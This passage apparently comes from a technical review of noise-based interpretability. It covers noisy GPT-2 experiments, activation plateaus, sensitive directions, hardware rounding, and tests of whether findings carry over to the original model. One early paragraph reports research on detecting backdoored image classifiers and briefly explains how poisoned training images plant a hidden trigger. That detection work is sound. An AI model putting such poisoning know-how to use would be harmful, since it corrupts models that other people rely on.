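where v_ℓ depends only on the noise and the weight matrices, and r_ℓ stays below a limit that doesn't depend on σ. Everything that comes from the image is in r_ℓ. Dividing all the class scores by σ doesn't change which is highest, and r_ℓ/σ shrinks to nothing as σ grows. The constants that each layer adds are in r_ℓ too, so they drop out along with the image.

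A network's predictions under heavy noise can still be informative about the original network. Ren and colleagues tested networks with backdoors, using five kinds of attack and three architectures. An attacker creates a backdoor by adding a few doctored images to the training data so that a hidden trigger always produces a chosen class. Under heavy noise, the predictions of ordinary networks spread over many classes, while backdoored networks predicted the attacker's class in the vast majority of runs. The effect was weaker in DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, and its predictions spread out again as the noise increased further.

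A backdoored network classifies clean images normally, so its behaviour under heavy noise is nothing like its usual behaviour. The noise still revealed a real property of the weights, which we know because the researchers had planted it. A finding from a noisy network can therefore hold for the original even when the two behave differently, but confirming it requires independent knowledge of the original. Heavy noise also can't show how the network treats any particular image, because the image no longer has any influence.

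### Plateaus in language models

Large changes to a single activation can have little effect on a language model's predictions. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated the residual stream vector in random directions without changing its length. They did this early in GPT-2 small, at the last position of 10-token texts. The model's predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. This plateau was absent when they started from a random vector instead of a real activation.

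This is close to the noise at which Murphy's retrained GPT-2 began to deteriorate, an even σ of about 0.74, which turns each read by roughly 37°. The agreement may be a coincidence, because Heimersheim and Mendel disturbed one position once and left the rest of the computation exact, while Murphy added noise at all 25 reads and let the weights adapt. Heimersheim also cautioned that the plateau result might only show that GPT-2 behaves strangely on unfamiliar activations.

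Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved in a straight line from one prompt's real activation to another's. They tested OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts. The output typically stayed near the first prompt's, jumped somewhere in the middle and then stayed near the second's. The jump was sharper in larger models and after more training. In models with random weights, the output changed almost evenly along the line.

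For some pairs of prompts, the output didn't jump. In the smallest Qwen2 model, going from "a cloud of mist" to "a cloud of dust" changed the output gradually. Janiak and colleagues took this to mean that both prompts lie in the same stable region. They also found Gemma to be an exception to the general pattern, though later researchers measured plateaus in Gemma-2-9B.

The plateaus come mainly from the MLP blocks. In *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) found that the plateaus in GPT-2 Large became flatter with each additional layer between the change and the measurement. Holding the MLP outputs fixed removed the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs fixed made little difference. Shinkle and Heimersheim repeated the test on a version of the model that other researchers had fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm, and the curves were almost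 identical. Making the same measurement on both models showed that the finding held despite the changes to the architecture and weights.

Plateaus help when noise is added to a frozen network, because later layers can absorb some of it. But a noisy activation must also resemble real ones in ways that are hard to imitate. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, compared real activations with artificial ones drawn from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance, in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Real activations usually grew longer from layer to layer, while the artificial ones tended to shrink. At the layer in each model where growth best separated the two kinds, a randomly chosen real activation grew more than an artificial one 96.5% to 99.7% of the time.

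Pairs of real activations also lay in separate basins, which are regions where later layers pull nearby activations together. The layers pushed activations apart in the zone between the basins. Pairs of artificial activations generally shared one basin. After several more layers, the artificial activations began to grow like real ones, which Finlayson and colleagues interpret as error correction.

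Bottleneck Attribution matches only the mean and variance of each unit, so its noise is less realistic than these Gaussian samples. If the layers respond differently even to the Gaussian samples than to real activations, a frozen network's response to strong noise may largely reflect how it recovers from unfamiliar activations.

### What random directions miss

Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 in each of GPT-2 small's 768 coordinates has a length of about 14, but it typically moves the activation by only 0.5 along any direction chosen in advance. A model that tolerates this noise may still react strongly to a much shorter change along a direction that carries information it uses. Tolerance of noise therefore doesn't show that a model ignores all differences of that length. The overlap between two real inputs avoids this problem because it uses the actual difference between them.

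Early evidence for especially sensitive directions was mixed. Heimersheim and Mendel found that GPT-2's output changed sooner when they moved an activation towards another real activation than when they moved it in a random direction. Heimersheim later lost some confidence in this result because *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) found that the choice of random baseline could explain much of the difference. Sparse autoencoders approximate each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. The errors in these approximations had seemed unusually disruptive, but they no longer did when compared with the paper's better baseline.

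Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, found more evidence that GPT-2 is more sensitive to real activations. They also built artificial activations from sparse-autoencoder directions, which lacked the plateaus found around real ones.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, used a more careful test. They found directions for concepts such as gender by averaging the differences between activations for matched prompts ("He ran home" and "She ran home"). They then rotated an early activation towards one direction, towards another, and towards mixtures of the two, and recorded how far each rotation had to go before the activation near the end of the model changed by a set amount. Let u₁ and u₂ be the parts of the change along the two directions, each divided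 by the amount needed when that direction acts alone. The results fit

u₁^p + u₂^p = 1.

If p is 2, an even mixture works as well as either direction alone. If p is higher, the mixture has to be larger to have the same effect, so the model is more sensitive to the pure directions. In Gemma-2-9B, the median p was 2.30 for concept directions and 2.02 for random ones. Averages of differences between unrelated activations also gave 2.02, so using real activations doesn't by itself explain the higher value for concept directions. That value was also above 2 in five other language models.

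The effect is consistent but small. With p = 2.3, an even mixture has to be about 5% larger than with p = 2. The true features may have a higher p. In an artificial network with known features, p was 3 to 3.4 for the exact directions and fell towards 2 with rotation away from them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim note that plateaus could also come from a general robustness unrelated to correcting errors in particular features.

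How large a change an ordinary model tolerates depends on the direction of the change, how many layers follow, and whether a boundary between regions is nearby. This makes it harder to choose one noise level that represents the model's precision.

### Does the hardware supply a noise level?

Digital computers round numbers, but the size of the rounding error depends on the number format, so rounding doesn't give every network the same natural σ. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 keeps eight significant binary digits. Between 1 and 2, its numbers are 1/128 apart, so the typical rounding error is about 0.002. The other common 16-bit format, float16, has errors about eight times smaller in this range. An 8-bit format that divides the range from −4 to 4 into 256 equal steps has a typical error of about 0.009.

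These errors are tiny compared with the noise in Murphy's experiments, which began at σ = 0.05, a level meant to be nearly noiseless. If bfloat16 rounding were Gaussian noise with σ = 0.002, one read in GPT-2 small could carry up to about 4,800 nats, compared with 400 when the retrained model began to deteriorate. Rounding happens many times in each layer, so the errors can build up, but a single rounding step hides very little information. Murphy also trained the noisy models partly in bfloat16, so they had rounding errors as well as the added noise.

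Rounding also differs from noise in that it is normally deterministic. A computer that rounds to the nearest whole number always turns 0.49 into 0 and 0.51 into 1, so later layers can still distinguish them. It turns both 0.51 and 1.49 into 1, and the difference between them is lost. If Gaussian noise with the same typical error (σ = 0.29) were added instead, an ideal observer could identify which number of the first pair was sent about 51% of the time, close to chance, and which of the second pair about 96% of the time.

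After deterministic rounding, two activations are either identical or distinct, with a Bhattacharyya coefficient (BC) of 1 or 0. In a wide layer they are nearly always distinct. For example, if two activations differ by a hundredth of a rounding step in each of 768 coordinates, and the boundaries between steps fall at random, the chance that every coordinate rounds to the same value is 0.99^768, or about 0.04%. With Gaussian noise of the same typical size as the rounding error, an ideal observer would correctly identify which of the two activations produced the output only 68% of the time.

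Stochastic rounding, which some systems use for training at low precision, behaves like noise. It rounds 0.49 up with probability 0.49 and 0.51 up with probability 0.51, so the total variation distance (TV) between the results is only 0.02. Ordinary processors can also give slightly different results for the same input, because the sum of rounded numbers depends on the order in which they are added, which may change from run to run on a busy server. That variation is tiny and nobody controls its distribution, so it is a poor basis for calculating overlap.

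Analogue chips are a better candidate. Many store weights as electrical conductances and multiply by passing currents through them, and the currents fluctuate. If the fluctuations are new in every run and later layers receive only the fluctuating values, the chip is a noisy channel, and the DPI applies to it directly. Errors in writing the weights to the chip don't count as this kind of noise, because they stay the same from run to run and amount to a different set of weights. The designers may also keep the residual stream in digital memory, which would let information bypass the noise. A limit that holds for the chip may not hold for the same weights on a digital processor.

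### Testing whether a finding transfers

Matching outputs is the easiest test, and Murphy has done it. It even supports a guarantee. For two inputs, let T₁ and T₂ be the original model's predicted distributions, and S₁ and S₂ the noisy model's, averaged over the noise. Since TV obeys the triangle inequality,

TV(T₁, T₂) ≤ TV(T₁, S₁) + TV(S₁, S₂) + TV(S₂, T₂).

If the noisy model's predictions are within 0.1 of the original's on both inputs, and the overlap at a cut keeps the noisy model's two predictions within 0.05 of each other, the original's predictions can differ by at most 0.25. That difference can also be measured directly by running the original on both inputs. The noisy model is needed for claims about what happens inside the network, but similar outputs don't establish that those claims hold for the original, because two networks can give the same outputs through different internal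 computations.

A stronger test would compare the two models' internal activations. Researchers could take the original model's exact streams, calculate how much each pair would overlap under the retrained model's noise, and compare that with the same pair's overlap in the retrained model. In the example with questions and statements, this would show that retraining had made the difference thirty times larger. Murphy started from the original weights, which makes a close match more likely, but the published comparison uses the two models' outputs.

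The attention heads allow an even simpler check. With equal Gaussian noise in every direction, the share of the Bhattacharyya distance that remains in a head's key equals the share of the squared difference that lies in the 64 dimensions the key uses, whatever the noise level. The same should be nearly true for small differences on the LayerNorm sphere, so researchers could calculate these shares in unmodified GPT-2 without adding noise. If the same seven heads stood out, the finding would hold for the original; otherwise, retraining would be the likely reason the two networks differ.

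Finding the same heads at several noise levels and in several training runs would also help. In the earlier vision study, one head recurred across runs with the same penalty on information, but few heads matched between runs with different penalties. Murphy's result for GPT-2's heads comes from one model with one noise budget.

The best evidence would be to make a prediction from the noisy model and then confirm it with an experiment on the original. Finlayson and colleagues did something similar without noise. They predicted that pushing an activation from an English basin exactly into a Chinese one would change the language more reliably than a push of fixed strength. On text not used for tuning, the exact push lowered the share of non-Chinese tokens from 8.2% to 6.6%.

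The links to induction found with noisy LayerNorm were already known from the original GPT-2, so the noisy model agreed with earlier results but didn't predict new ones. Head 4.7 has no such link, so it could be used to test whether a finding from the noisy model holds in the original. Researchers could give that head alone, in the original model, the activations from the other version of the text and see whether its output changes more than that of other heads.

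If two inputs overlap almost completely at a cut in the noisy model, replacing one input's activations with the other's at the same cut in the original should hardly change the output. A large change would show that the original relies on a distinction that the noisy model has lost. Murphy leaves for future work the question of when such conclusions transfer to the original.
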